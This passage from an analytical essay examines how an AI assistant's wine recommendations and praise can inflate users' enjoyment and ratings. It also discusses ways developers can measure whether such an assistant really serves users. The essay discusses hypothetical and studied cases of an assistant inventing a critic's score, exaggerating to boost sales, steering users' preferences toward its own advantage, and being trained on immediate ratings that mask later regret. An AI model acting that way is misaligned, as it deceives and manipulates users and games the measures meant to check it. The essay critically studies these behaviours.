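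*Beauty Is Human* gives good reason to take this reverse explanation seriously. It analyses an online test in which people judged whether each of 50 unlabelled pictures was by a human or an AI, then chose a favourite. They were 22 percentage points more likely to judge a picture human-made if it was their favourite. When people rated poems before guessing the author, each extra point on a seven-point scale went with an 11.5 percentage point higher chance of guessing "human". People may have treated their enjoyment as a sign that a human wrote the poem.

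*Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) found a similar link in music. Of the listeners who preferred the AI's calm piece, 94% thought a human had composed it, but so did 77% of all the listeners in their group.

A user who enjoys a recommended wine may conclude that the assistant understands their taste, even if the match was luck. Researchers who only asked users how much they trusted an assistant and how much they liked its choices could then mistake that trust for a cause of the enjoyment when it was a result.

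### How much accuracy to credit to influence

No study has measured both knowledge and influence for ratings of the same items, but the MovieLens data and the laboratory experiments allow a rough estimate. Suppose, as before, that a displayed prediction *p* moves the rating *y* a fraction *a* of the way from the blind rating *b*:

*y* = (1 − *a*)*b* + *ap*

The correlation between predictions and ratings then has two parts. The first is knowledge, which comes from the relationship between *p* and *b*. The second is influence, which equals *a* times the standard deviation of the predictions, divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. This part would remain even if the predictions had nothing to do with the user's taste. Dividing it by the whole correlation gives the share due to influence.

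The laboratory experiments suggest values of *a* of about 0.17 for television shows and 0.35 for jokes. The errors that Chen and colleagues report imply that the ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.2 stars. They also report how widely the site's predictions varied in each part of their sample:

| Films | Spread of predictions (standard deviation) | Correlation with ratings | Share due to influence if *a* = 0.17 | Share due to influence if *a* = 0.35 |
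|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad selection | 0.61 | 0.54 | 16% | 34% |
| New releases | 0.55 | 0.47 | 17% | 35% |
| From the site's top hundred for the member | 0.44 | 0.21 | 30% | 62% |

The true shares are probably lower, because these were calculated as if every member saw the prediction and responded like a laboratory participant. The calculation also uses the same spread of ratings for all three groups. Members' guesses varied more for the broad selection, so its ratings probably did too, which would lower the share for those films further.

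Influence could matter most for the top hundred films because the site gave them all similarly high predictions, which did little to distinguish the ones a member would prefer. When a prediction reflects so little knowledge, even a weak influence can account for much of its accuracy. This could also be true of obscure films. For the third of films with the fewest earlier ratings, the correlation between the site's predictions and members' ratings was only 0.13, which influence alone could have produced.

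Correlation doesn't show whether predictions are consistently too high, and influence can hide part of this error by raising the ratings. The site's predictions were on average 0.51 stars higher than the ratings members gave. If seeing the predictions raised ratings by as much as it did in the laboratory, the predictions would be 0.6 to 0.8 stars higher than ratings from members who hadn't seen them.

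Influence accounts for a larger share when the prediction is about a choice. It accounted for 40% to 70% of the apparent advantage of a good match on OkCupid, and for about 60% of the viewing of recommended films on MovieLens. It accounted for almost nothing in puzzles and mouse clicks, where researchers can check the result.

A wine recommendation probably resembles the films in the top hundred. The assistant suggests only bottles it expects the user to like, so its predictions will all be high and close together. The user has usually not tried the wine and may be unsure what to expect, as were the members whose expectations moved towards the site's prediction. An assistant could therefore have a good record with wine while knowing fairly little about which of its recommendations the user would like best.

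## Does enjoyment that a prediction creates benefit the user?

An assistant that knows little about wine could still give its users better evenings if its praise makes wine more enjoyable. Suppose hearing "you will love this" raises a user's actual enjoyment of a bottle from 3.5 stars to 4. Whether the extra half star benefits the user depends on what makes an experience good for someone, and on what else the assistant could have said or recommended.

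### Enjoyment as a benefit whatever its cause

Economists usually infer what something is worth to people from their choices. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, call this worth *decision utility* and contrast it with *experienced utility*, which is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. They imagine a patient with severe amnesia who owns two toasters, one of which gives electric shocks. The patient never remembers the shocks, so is equally willing to use either toaster. The two toasters therefore have the same decision utility, even though the one that gives shocks has lower experienced utility.

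Kahneman and colleagues start from *instant utility*, the pleasure or displeasure of a single moment. Under their axioms, the value of an episode is the sum of its moments over time, once they are converted to a suitable common scale. The crucial axiom is separability: replacing one stretch of experience with a better one improves the whole, whatever came before or after it. This is reasonable only if instant utility already includes any effect of what the person remembers or expects. The cause of a pleasure therefore isn't counted separately, so half an hour of equally delicious wine has the same value whether the grapes or the assistant's praise made it delicious.

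Looking forward to the wine is also a benefit. In *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption*, Loewenstein (1987) asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay for a kiss from a film star of their choice. On average, they would pay nearly 1.8 times as much for a kiss in three days as for an immediate one. In another survey, 84% of 37 students preferred a French restaurant dinner next weekend to the same dinner this weekend. Loewenstein attributes such choices to *savouring*, the pleasure of anticipation. In his model, savouring increases with how much pleasure is coming, how vividly the person can imagine it and how soon it will arrive. Praise on Monday could therefore increase the savouring of a bottle planned for Saturday by making it seem better and easier to imagine.

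Suppose the user drinks a glass over 30 minutes and gets 2 units of pleasure a minute, or 60 in all. Praise raises the rate to 2.4 units a minute, or 72 in all, and gives the user ten minutes of pleasant anticipation during the week, which adds another 10. If the user also feels slightly let down for five minutes, which subtracts 5, the total is 77, so on this accounting the praise added 17 units.

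Savouring has limits. Loewenstein argues that people who keep postponing a treat may stop believing they will ever have it, and then can't savour it. Similarly, a user who distrusts the assistant would get little pleasure from its promises. Savouring can also replace the experience. Some children hoard their Halloween sweets until they go stale, and Loewenstein sees adults do something similar with bottles of wine.

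Kahneman and colleagues apply their theory only after "a separate value judgment" has made experienced utility a relevant criterion, so they do not hold that pleasure is all that matters. This value judgment is easy to make for a glass of wine, which people drink largely for pleasure, and much harder for a news article or a medical treatment.

A better rating doesn't always mean a better experience. In one trial, doctors left the instrument in place for about an extra minute at the end of a colonoscopy for half of 682 patients, without telling them. The extra minute was uncomfortable, but for many patients it was milder than what came before. These patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant than the others did, because people's memories depend heavily on the worst moment and the end. By the theory's own standard, the extra minute harmed patients unless the better memory made them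 more willing to return for a test they needed.

Separability also implies that if the user later learns the assistant lied about the wine, the discovery adds an unpleasant moment but does not reduce the evening's value. Many people will reject this implication. *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility* (Mitrouchev, 2023) raises philosophical problems with the separability axiom and with the assumption that the timing of a pleasure does not affect its value.

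### Enjoyment that rests on a false belief

Suppose the assistant invents a score of 96 from a famous critic, and the user enjoys the wine and rates it 4.5 stars. The user thought they were appreciating an exceptional wine, but they were mostly responding to the invented score. If they wanted a good wine and not just the feeling of drinking one, they didn't get it. The false belief can also harm them later, because they may buy a case, give bottles to friends who haven't heard about the score, and misjudge their own taste.

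Someone who thinks only experience matters can reply that these later harms already count, because they make future evenings worse. If no future evening is worse, then on this view the user hasn't been harmed. This position is consistent, but it implies that a user whom the assistant deceives for life is as well off as one who has the same feelings and knows the truth.

One way to avoid both extremes is to ask whether the user would still endorse the enjoyment after learning how it came about. Suppose the assistant had truthfully said that the wine spent two years in oak and suggested looking for a hint of vanilla. The user could learn that this suggestion had increased their enjoyment and not mind. A user who learned that the critic's score was invented would probably feel cheated. "You will love this" falls somewhere between, depending on the assistant's grounds for saying it.

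*Getting More Out of Wine* (Smith, 2019) gives a reason to treat informative expectations differently from bare praise. Experienced tasters use what they know about a wine to form questions that they can answer by tasting it. A taster who knows the vineyard and the vintage may notice that the wine is worse than it should be, while someone who has heard only that they will love it has nothing in particular to check.

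One problem with the endorsement test is that a user's approval may come from the influence being tested. A user who buys the praised wine every week seems to endorse it, but *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that repeated choices may reflect an existing preference, the effect of earlier exposure, or both. The test can also be too strict if it requires the enjoyment to survive the explanation. A magic trick is less fun once it has been explained, but few people resent the magician for fooling them.

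An assistant could avoid some of these problems by asking users in advance whether they want encouragement or only its best estimate. It should not assume the answer. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence users, mostly because they wanted to make their own decisions or wanted the AI to be impartial. The others did not necessarily approve of influence, and the question was broader than praise for a wine.

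### The argument from alternatives

Even enjoyment that the user fully endorses may not justify the recommendation. Suppose that praise adds half a star of real enjoyment to any wine:

| Wine | Enjoyment without praise | Enjoyment with praise |
|---|---|---|
| The user's usual wine | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Wine A | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| Wine B | 4.0 | 4.5 |

The assistant recommends and praises wine A. The user gives it 4 stars, half a star more than they normally give their usual wine, and is pleased with the advice. But the assistant could have produced the same enjoyment by praising the usual wine already in the kitchen, and wine B would have given the user 4.5 stars. The effect of praise is therefore a reason to praise some wine, but not to choose wine A in particular.

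More generally, if *b* is how much the user would enjoy a wine without praise and *h* is what praise adds, then:

advantage of A over B = (*b*<sub>A</sub> − *b*<sub>B</sub>) + (*h*<sub>A</sub> − *h*<sub>B</sub>)

When praise helps both wines equally, the last bracket is zero and only the difference between the wines remains, which here is half a star in favour of B.

Praise can also hide a poor recommendation. Suppose that a user would give wine A 3.5 stars and wine B 4 without any prediction, and that enjoyment moves 30% of the way towards the assistant's prediction. If the assistant predicts 5 stars for A and accurately predicts 4 for B, the user enjoys them at 3.95 and 4. Even a user who tried both would hardly notice that B was better, and one who tried only A would have no reason to suspect it.

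Smith describes something similar in the era when the critic Robert Parker's scores dominated the market. Consumers were said to be buying wines they didn't really like because Parker had given them 90 points or more, although Smith adds "if true". Wines with the highest scores also became too expensive for most people. Praise that raises a wine's price can therefore lead users to pay more and miss a wine they would have liked better.

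Praise may do less for a wine the user already knows well. Suppose the user would enjoy unfamiliar wine A and their usual wine equally without praise. If praise adds 0.5 stars to A but only 0.1 to the usual wine, recommending A leaves the user 0.4 stars better off than recommending the usual wine. This is a real advantage of trying something new on good advice, but it isn't a reason to recommend A over wine B if B is just as unfamiliar.

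### Pleasant optimism and worse decisions

Praise also affects how much people buy, what they pay and what they give up. *Optimal Expectations* (Brunnermeier and Parker, 2005) models, for beliefs in general, the trade-off between the pleasure of expecting good things and the worse choices people make by acting on those expectations. "Optimal" beliefs maximize a person's average happiness over time, counting both the pleasure of anticipation and what actually happens.

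A little optimism usually benefits the user. Near the best decision, a slight mistake reduces the benefit very little, while the user feels the extra anticipation at once. Suppose the benefit of buying *x* bottles of a wine, after subtracting the price, is *x* − *x*²/20. The best order is 10 bottles, which gives a benefit of 5 units. A user who overestimates the value of each bottle by 10% will order 11. Suppose also that looking forward to the wine gives pleasure equal to 20% of the benefit the user expects.

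| Overestimate | Bottles ordered | Pleasure of anticipation | Actual benefit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 6.00 |
| 10% | 11 | 1.21 | 4.95 | 6.16 |
| 20% | 12 | 1.44 | 4.80 | 6.24 |
| 50% | 15 | 2.25 | 3.75 | 6.00 |
| 100% | 20 | 4.00 | 0.00 | 4.00 |

An overestimate of 10% adds 0.21 units of anticipation and reduces benefit by only 0.05 units. Doubling the overestimate quadruples the loss, to 0.20 units. The sum of anticipation and benefit is highest at an overestimate of about 25%, and by 50% the user is no better off than with an accurate belief.

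Unlimited optimism can remove a person's reason to act. *A Behavioral Defense of Rational Expectations* gives a simple case in which a person can reach a goal through unpleasant effort or through luck. If the person values optimism and can believe anything, they will believe that luck alone is sure to be enough. They then make no effort, enjoy looking forward to certain success, and on average end up with less.

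The model differs from the wine case in two ways, which limits its use as a defence of an assistant that exaggerates slightly. First, beliefs in the model don't change the payoff itself. With wine, optimism has an additional benefit if praise improves the taste, and an additional drawback if it leads to disappointment. Second, people in the model don't know that their beliefs are biased, so the model doesn't show whether they would accept the bias if they did.

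Brunnermeier and Parker choose the beliefs that are best for the person who holds them, but an assistant's developer may have other aims. In the table, a developer who earns a commission on each bottle would prefer the user to overestimate by 100%, because the user then buys 20 bottles, even though the user gets no benefit beyond the pleasure of anticipation.

In the model, optimal beliefs are closer to the truth when mistakes do more harm, so exaggeration is harder to defend for a holiday than for a cheap bottle of wine. Encouragement also does less harm once the user has decided, so an assistant could compare wines without exaggerating while the user is choosing, then point out the attractions of the chosen one after the user has opened it. But by making the evening better, this encouragement will still influence whether the user buys the wine again.

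### Is a self-fulfilling assurance manipulative?

Invented scores are lies, but some assurances become true when the assistant gives them. In the earlier threshold example, the user's enjoyment of a wine was 4 stars after a high prediction and 3 after a low one, so both predictions were accurate. If the user will enjoy the wine only when told so, an assistant that foresees this can say "you will enjoy it" without stating a falsehood.

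A prediction that creates enjoyment may still mislead the user. Someone whose adviser says "you will enjoy this wine" will normally conclude that the adviser knows something about the wine or about their taste. If an AI assistant's only basis for the prediction is that making it will cause the enjoyment, that conclusion is false, and the user may rely on it when deciding what to pay or whether to look further. A nervous swimmer whose coach says "you can do this" is in a different position, because both know the coach is trying to encourage.

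A defender of the assurance can answer that the assistant has no neutral option, since saying nothing would also affect the evening by leaving the user to drink the wine without encouragement. If predictions of 3 and 4 would each come true if made, choosing the one that gives the user a better evening seems kind. This is a strong reply to the charge of lying. But being able to choose between true predictions gives the assistant power, and the user can't tell whether it chose for their sake or the seller's.

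A reasonable test for manipulation is whether the assurance would still work if the assistant explained its reason for giving it. The closest case that has been analyzed in detail is in medicine, where doctors can give patients a placebo and let them think it is a real treatment.

*Lay perspectives of the open-label placebo rationale* summarises the ethical debate over deceptive placebos. Some health researchers defend them when no other treatment is available, or when the deception is trivial and does not seriously threaten the patient's autonomy. Most ethicists object that doctors have a duty to be honest. Deception may also damage patients' trust and lead them to disengage from care. A lack of alternatives cannot justify deceiving someone about wine, since the shop has other bottles, but triviality is a much better defence there. However, an assistant may give similar assurances to millions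 of people, who also rely on it for more serious matters, so the loss of trust could be large even if each deception is small.

### Does the effect survive openness?

Doctors may be able to avoid the dilemma with an *open-label placebo*, which patients take knowing that it contains no active drug. *Placebos without Deception* (Kaptchuk, Friedlander and colleagues, 2010) tested one for three weeks on patients with irritable bowel syndrome, challenging the common belief that placebos need concealment. *Effects of open-label placebos across populations and outcomes* (Fendel, Tiersch and colleagues, 2025) combined 60 such trials with 4,648 participants. On average, open-label placebos improved outcomes by 0.35 standard deviations compared with control groups, a small effect. The results were consistent among patients but varied widely among generally healthy people, and open-label placebos may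 have no effect in some settings.

Openness may still weaken the effect. Buergler, Sezer and colleagues (2023), in *The roles of expectation, comparator, administration route, and population in open-label placebo*, compared both kinds of placebo with no treatment, in standard deviations:

| Participants | Deceptive placebo | Open placebo pill |
|---|---|---|
| People with existing complaints | 0.76 | 0.46 |
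| Volunteers with symptoms induced in an experiment | 0.50 | 0.10 |

The estimates suggest that an open pill keeps about 60% of the effect for people with existing complaints and 20% for volunteers, but these shares are very uncertain. The estimate of 0.10 has a 95% range from −0.60 to 0.80, open nasal placebos did much better among volunteers (0.43), and only two of the trials on existing complaints included a deceptive placebo. Direct comparisons would be more informative. In *Can an Open-Label Placebo Be as Effective as a Deceptive Placebo?*, Druart, Longsworth and colleagues (2020) designed one with 126 healthy people to test whether a detailed explanation of how placebos relieve pain could make up for the lack of deception.

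The explanation given with an open placebo seems to affect how well it works. Among people with existing complaints, Buergler and colleagues found that open placebos given without any attempt to raise expectations did about half a standard deviation worse than open placebo pills given with such an attempt. Fendel and colleagues found an effect of 0.38 with an encouraging explanation and 0.11 without, although this difference could be due to chance.

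But doctors can be open about a placebo and still exaggerate what it will do. They usually tell participants that the placebo effect is powerful and that the body responds automatically. An average effect of 0.35 is hardly powerful, and for objectively measured outcomes it was only 0.09, which is compatible with no effect. In *Open-Label Placebo Injection for Chronic Back Pain With Functional Neuroimaging*, an open placebo reduced pain after treatment by 0.61 points on an 11-point scale compared with usual care, but the effect was not significant over the whole year of follow-up.

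The lack of an objective effect matters less for wine, since people drink it for enjoyment. But participants in these trials knew which group they were in, and the clearest gains were self-reported, so they may have reported more benefit than they felt.

An assistant's equivalent of an open placebo might be to say, "People often enjoy a wine more when they expect to like it, so give this one a fair chance." The trials are some evidence that this would keep part of the benefit. But that part may be small, because a wine drinker is probably more like the volunteers than like patients who want relief.

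### Which of the user's preferences should count?

Openness does less to settle this question when an assistant changes what the user wants. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this problem formally. Developers usually train an AI to maximise a single *reward function*, a rule that scores each outcome. In the paper's model, a person instead has a different reward function for each "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences. A user who expects a superb wine is therefore in a different state than if they expected an ordinary one, and may score the same recommendation differently.

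In one of their examples, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob does not want to see them, but if he became a conspiracy theorist he would want to see them always. A wine assistant could create a milder version of the same conflict. Suppose a user with simple tastes doesn't want an expensive hobby. The assistant can leave the user alone, which is worth 0 a month, or promote fine wine. The user's original preferences score each month of promotion at −1. After one month the user has become an enthusiast, who scores each month at +1. The totals over three months are:

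| Preferences that count | Leave the user alone | Promote fine wine |
|---|---|---|
| Those the user had at the start | 0 | −3 |
| Those the user has in each month | 0 | −1 + 1 + 1 = 1 |
| Those the user has at the end | 0 | 3 |

An assistant that serves the user's original preferences leaves the user alone, while one that serves their current or final preferences turns them into an enthusiast. Carroll and colleagues call such a situation *normatively ambiguous*, meaning that no course of action is best under every reward function the person could come to have. The ambiguity remains even though the example assumes that the assistant knows exactly what the user would want in every state.

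They argue that current methods make this choice implicitly. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time roughly follow the user's preferences at each moment. Chatbots trained on people's judgments of finished replies come closer to following the user's final preferences, which gives them the strongest incentive to shift those preferences in their favour.

Always following people's original preferences would avoid turning them into enthusiasts against their original wishes, but it can confine them to what they want now. Kahneman and colleagues mention that people learn to like coffee and chilli peppers and acquire a passion for opera, and Smith describes a first taste of a great wine as transformative. Original preferences can also lead to misery. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man wants above all to be a poet but would hate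 the life once he had it. An assistant that always followed his original preference would push him into that life and keep him there.

The formal structure doesn't determine which preferences should take priority. Carroll and colleagues show that the influence can seem welcome when the same numbers come with a different story. If the table described a friend who patiently introduced the user to classical music, many readers would give priority to the final preferences.

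Carroll and colleagues therefore propose a cautious standard. An assistant's behaviour is *unambiguously desirable* if it scores at least as high as doing nothing would under every reward function the user could come to have. Promoting fine wine fails because it scores −3 under the user's original preferences. Finding a wine that the user likes better, at a price they are happy with, would probably pass.

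Being better than doing nothing is a low bar, as the argument from alternatives shows. Carroll and colleagues also require that no other acceptable behaviour be at least as good by every reward function and better by at least one. This would rule out praising wine A when praising wine B would serve the user better in every state. But when a person's possible preferences conflict sharply, doing nothing is often the only behaviour that passes. Each of the eight standards they compare either permits some undesirable influence or is too cautious to be useful.

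*Constructive Alignment* (2026) suggests limiting the amount of influence instead of deciding which influence is legitimate. It compares how a person's preferences would develop with the AI and under a baseline, then caps both the total difference and how much it can grow at each step. A single "you will love this" would fall well within the caps, but a year of such remarks that turned a frugal drinker into a collector might exceed them. The caps would also restrict changes the user would welcome, and applying them requires estimating what the user would have come to like without the assistant.

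## How to measure whether an assistant serves its user

If praise can make a mediocre wine look like a good recommendation, an assistant's accuracy and its users' ratings can't show that it helps them. Developers can get better evidence by randomly varying which wine users receive, whether the assistant praises it, and when they hear the praise.

### Splitting a gain of 0.7 stars

Suppose developers randomly divide users into four groups. Everyone drinks one glass of wine and then rates it. The averages below are invented.

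| Wine | Praise from the assistant | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary alternative | None | 3.4 |
| Assistant's pick | None | 3.6 |
| Assistant's pick | After drinking, just before rating | 3.9 |
| Assistant's pick | Before drinking | 4.1 |

In normal use, the assistant praises its pick before the user drinks it. Developers who compared those ratings with ratings of the ordinary wine would report a gain of 0.7 stars. The other two groups show where the gain came from:

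- The selection value is 3.6 − 3.4 = 0.2 stars, because nobody heard praise for either wine.
- The report effect is 3.9 − 3.6 = 0.3 stars, because the praise came too late to change the drinking.
- The experience effect is 4.1 − 3.9 = 0.2 stars, because both groups heard the same praise but only one heard it in time to affect the drinking.

Users therefore enjoyed the assistant's pick 0.4 stars more than the ordinary wine, and the other 0.3 stars existed only in the ratings.

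This split assumes that praise after use changes only the report, and by as much as praise before use does. The two amounts may differ, as with the television episode. If praise before use directly adds 0.2 stars to the report, the experience effect is 0.3 stars instead of 0.2. If it adds 0.4, the effect is 0.1. Neither the selection value nor the 0.5-star total effect of praise depends on this assumption.

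The selection value depends on the alternative. The wine an assistant recommends may easily beat the user's usual wine but be no better than the shop's best seller, so developers should choose the comparison before they see the results. They could also add a group that hears praise for the ordinary wine, since praise may increase people's enjoyment of that wine just as much.

### Leaving the prediction out

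When two groups try the same item and only one sees a prediction, the difference in their ratings is the total effect of the prediction. The drawback is that users who see no prediction go without the assistant's advice or encouragement on that occasion.

The comparison works only if saying nothing is neutral. A user who normally hears "you will love this" may take silence as doubt and expect less from the wine. Praise would then appear to add more than it does. Developers can reduce this problem by having the assistant give plain facts, such as the grape and region, instead of saying nothing, or by telling users that some recommendations will come without comment.

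A prediction can also change who tries the item. Suppose half of users would give a wine 4 stars and half would give it 3. Without a prediction, only the users who would like it more try it, so it averages 4. With a prediction, everyone tries it and gives it 0.3 stars more than they otherwise would, so it averages 3.8. A developer who compared these averages would conclude that the prediction lowered ratings, though it raised every user's rating. To avoid this error, developers can let users choose a wine first, and only then randomly decide who sees the prediction. They would need a separate experiment to measure how predictions affect what users choose.

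### Shifting predictions at random

Developers can also raise or lower displayed predictions at random, as in the joke experiment, or show good and bad matches with each other's scores, as OkCupid did. This measures how much each extra displayed star adds to the user's rating, regardless of what the assistant knows about the user's taste. It doesn't show whether users enjoy the experience more or only rate it higher. The method also assumes that users respond to an altered prediction as they would to a genuine one, which may not hold if the alterations are large enough to look odd.

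Shifting the displayed predictions gives some users misleading advice. Smaller shifts mislead them less but require more data. Suppose each extra star displayed adds 0.3 stars to the user's rating, and ratings otherwise vary by about one star around the system's forecast. The table shows how many ratings developers would need for an 80% chance of detecting the effect if they raised half the predictions and lowered the other half.

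| Size of the shift | Ratings needed |
|---|---|
| 1.5 stars | 40 |
| 0.5 stars | 350 |
| 0.25 stars | 1,400 |

A large service could easily collect 1,400 ratings, and a quarter of a star is well within the normal error of such forecasts. If the service displays predictions in half-star steps, developers may not need to misstate anything, because they can randomly round a forecast of 3.75 to 3.5 or 4, which are equally close.

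### Recording predictions without showing them

A system can record a forecast and keep it hidden until the user has rated the item. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note in their survey that the economists Grunberg and Modigliani called such forecasts *private*. A private forecast cannot influence the user, so its accuracy measures the system's knowledge. The same was true of the earlier check with films that members had already rated.

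This assumes the forecast is private. An assistant that hides "4.5 stars" but puts the wine at the top of a list still reveals that the forecast is high. Users also seldom try wines with low forecasts. Developers can ask volunteers to taste a random selection, but the volunteers will drink some wines they dislike.

Hiding forecasts deprives users of information that might help them choose, so developers often test a new system silently while users keep seeing the old one's predictions. But those predictions influence the ratings used in the test. Suppose the old system predicts 4.5 stars for a wine that the user would rate 3.5 without a prediction, and the user rates it 3.8. A new system that correctly forecasts 3.5 will appear to be off by 0.3 stars, while one that repeats the old forecast of 4.5 will appear to be off by only 0.7. The better system's measured advantage shrinks from 1 star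 to 0.4.

### Half-blind tasting

Experiments with altered predictions or false prices usually deceive participants. Economists generally avoid deception because participants who expect researchers to lie stop believing the instructions, which spoils other researchers' experiments too. *Half-Blind Tasting* proposes a method that doesn't require false statements.

The Berkeley tasting used this method: people compared the same wine from a visible bottle and from one in a paper bag, and the price shown was always the real one. But the method relies on tasters assuming that the wines differ, which some would consider a milder form of deception. None of the 53 people in the pilot asked whether the wines were the same.

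In that pilot, seeing the $5 bottle clearly put tasters off, but it was uncertain how seeing the $50 bottle affected which glass they preferred. Only 18 people tasted the expensive wine because the budget was small, so the true share who prefer the visible bottle could be anywhere from about 35% to 80%.

The pilot has other weaknesses. Tasters saw the label and the price together, so either could have caused the effect. They also had to choose a favourite even if they noticed no difference. Most were economics graduate students and professors, whose reactions to prices may be unusual.

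To test an assistant this way, developers could serve a user two glasses of the same wine and have the assistant give its real prediction for only one of them. The result would combine the prediction's effect on the experience with its effect on the user's report. The test would be almost no burden to the user, but it only works for things that people can try twice without recognising them, such as coffee or wine but not films. A user who learned the trick could not take part again.

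### Estimating the effect from existing logs

Developers may be able to estimate a prediction's influence from ordinary records, without a new experiment. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, work out when this is possible. Let *x* stand for everything the developers know about a user and a wine, and *p* for the displayed prediction. The quantity they need is:

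M(*x*, *p*) = the average rating for users and wines described by *x* if the display is set to *p*

The natural approach is to train a second model that forecasts ratings from both *x* and *p*. Developers can then enter a different *p* to see what would have happened under another prediction.

This generally fails if the assistant always calculates *p* from *x* in the same way. If ratings always equal the prediction, the assistant may be predicting users' tastes perfectly, or users may be copying whatever number they see. Both explanations fit the log, and more data of the same kind won't help, because similar users always saw the same number for the same wine. In simulations by Mendler-Dünner and colleagues, including *p* in this situation made forecasts for a new system worse than leaving it out.

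The simplest solution is to add some randomness to the predictions. In the simulations, which used 200,000 records based on American census data and an invented response to predictions, even a little noise was enough. But the log supports conclusions only about predictions that the old system sometimes showed for similar cases. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues therefore recommend changing a system gradually rather than using the estimates to justify a very different one.

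Rounding can help measure the effect of a displayed forecast even without randomness. Suppose a service displays a forecast of 3.74 as 3.5 stars and one of 3.76 as 4. Wines just on either side of the boundary are almost equally good, so a sudden rise in ratings there probably comes from the display. If ratings rise by 0.15 stars across this half-star jump, each displayed star adds about 0.3. This estimate applies near the boundary. To extend it to other wines, developers have to assume that the effect of the display simply adds to the effect of the wine.

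The influence of displayed predictions on ratings can also be measured when the assistant's formula is more complex than the pattern of users' own liking. Suppose users' liking rises in a straight line with a wine's sweetness, but the assistant's formula also includes 0.1 times sweetness squared. If the ratings contain a term of 0.03 times sweetness squared, that term must have come from the display, so each displayed star adds 0.3 stars to the rating. This is the least convincing of the three methods for wine, because users' liking may well rise with sweetness up to a point and then fall.

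All three methods require a record of what the user saw, which research datasets rarely include. For an assistant that gives praise in words, developers would need to keep the full conversation. A language model's wording is usually partly random, so one user may read "a nice choice" where another reads "you will love this". Developers could use that variation as a natural experiment, but only if they account for the rest of the conversation, since an enthusiastic user may prompt warmer praise.

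Even a successful estimate covers only the combined effect on ratings. It also assumes that a prediction affects only the user who sees it, which is wrong if two users share the bottle and discuss it.

### Repeat choices and regret

Developers may learn more from what users do later than from an immediate rating. A few weeks after the tasting, they could let each user choose between a bottle of the assistant's pick and a bottle of the ordinary wine at the same price, with no comment on either. If users who heard praise choose the pick more often than users who didn't, the praise had a lasting effect. But they might be remembering the recommendation rather than the taste, so this test can't completely separate enjoyment of the wine from belief in the praise.

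Choices can also reveal mistakes that average ratings hide. Loepp, Donkers and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Item Consumption on Assessment of Recommendations in User Studies*, had people choose one of three short films from descriptions, watch all three, and then choose again. Average ratings hardly changed after watching, but people switched to a different film 62% of the time. If the second choice had been completely random, they would have switched about 67% of the time. The descriptions had apparently given people a fair idea of how good the films were on average, but little help in picking a favourite. (Some people may have switched because they thought they would have to watch their choice again.)

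Regret is a useful measure when a user discovers something about a product after buying it. *RLHS* tested two versions of a shopping chatbot with 200 people. One version was trained on ratings of its conversations, and the other on ratings that took a simulated outcome into account. A language model provided these ratings in place of real users. Each participant had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and asked the chatbot about the products before deciding whether to buy one. Participants then rated the service from 1 to 5, and buyers found out whether their product met the requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product, which gave the regret rate.

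| Chatbot trained on | Rating before the outcome | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate ratings | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Ratings after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

The immediate ratings did not show that one chatbot was much worse than the other. This is strong evidence for waiting to collect ratings when there is a fact for users to discover. Participants knew for certain whether their television had 8K resolution, but a user who drinks an overpraised wine may never learn that another would have been better.

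*What are you optimizing for?* (2021) suggests a measure that could work for matters of taste. A service would show users a summary of the past month's recommendations and how they had used them, give them time to reflect, and ask how happy they were with the result. They may notice, for example, that they keep buying wine they don't finish. But praise for a wine can influence how users remember it as well as how they rate it at the time, so developers still need to compare users randomly assigned to hear the praise with users who weren't.

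### Well-being weeks after asking an AI for advice

For personal advice, the relevant outcome may be how the user's life goes afterwards. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial with 2,302 people in the UK. Most participants spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024. A control group talked to it about hobbies and interests. The researchers used standard questionnaires to measure well-being before the conversation, just after it, and two to three weeks later. About 95% of participants took part in the final round.

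At the follow-up, 75.6% of people in the advice groups said they had followed the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group, where the chatbot gave some advice about hobbies. But on the combined well-being scale, the advice groups scored 0.09 points worse than the hobby group just after the conversation, with a 95% range of 0.03 to 0.15 points worse. By the follow-up, the difference was 0.02 points, with a range from 0.07 points worse to 0.04 better. Any lasting benefit over a chat about hobbies is therefore probably small.

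Luettgau and colleagues also asked whether the advice had made people feel better. On a five-point scale, people who said they had followed personal advice answered about 1 point higher than people who hadn't. The gap was just as large in the hobby group, which served as the control, so it doesn't show that personal advice works. People who follow advice may be more motivated, or more inclined to say that things have improved.

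The trial also varied whether the chatbot had access to participants' personal details. With access, 77.7% of participants reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% without it, and well-being at the follow-up was 0.05 points higher. But people who received personalised advice ended up no better off than the hobby group.

These results are limited because participants reported their own behaviour, had only one conversation, and used a model that is now well behind the best. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so the trial can't show whether advice from an AI is better than talking to a friend or to nobody.

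In *Tailored to you*, a Google DeepMind trial by Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), 992 people talked to a language model about relationships every day for five days. One group's model remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of their answers to a long survey, and a third's had no personal information. Changes in how competent, useful and close the AI seemed came more from repeated conversations than from personalisation, so a one-session test could miss them.

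The trial by Akbulut and colleagues had no group that stayed away from the AI. The experiment allows comparisons between the three models, but changes over the five days could also come from answering the same questions repeatedly. The researchers took their final measurements after the fifth conversation, and their measure of regret was about what people had told the AI. So the trial is better evidence of how users' attitudes develop than of whether the advice improved their lives.

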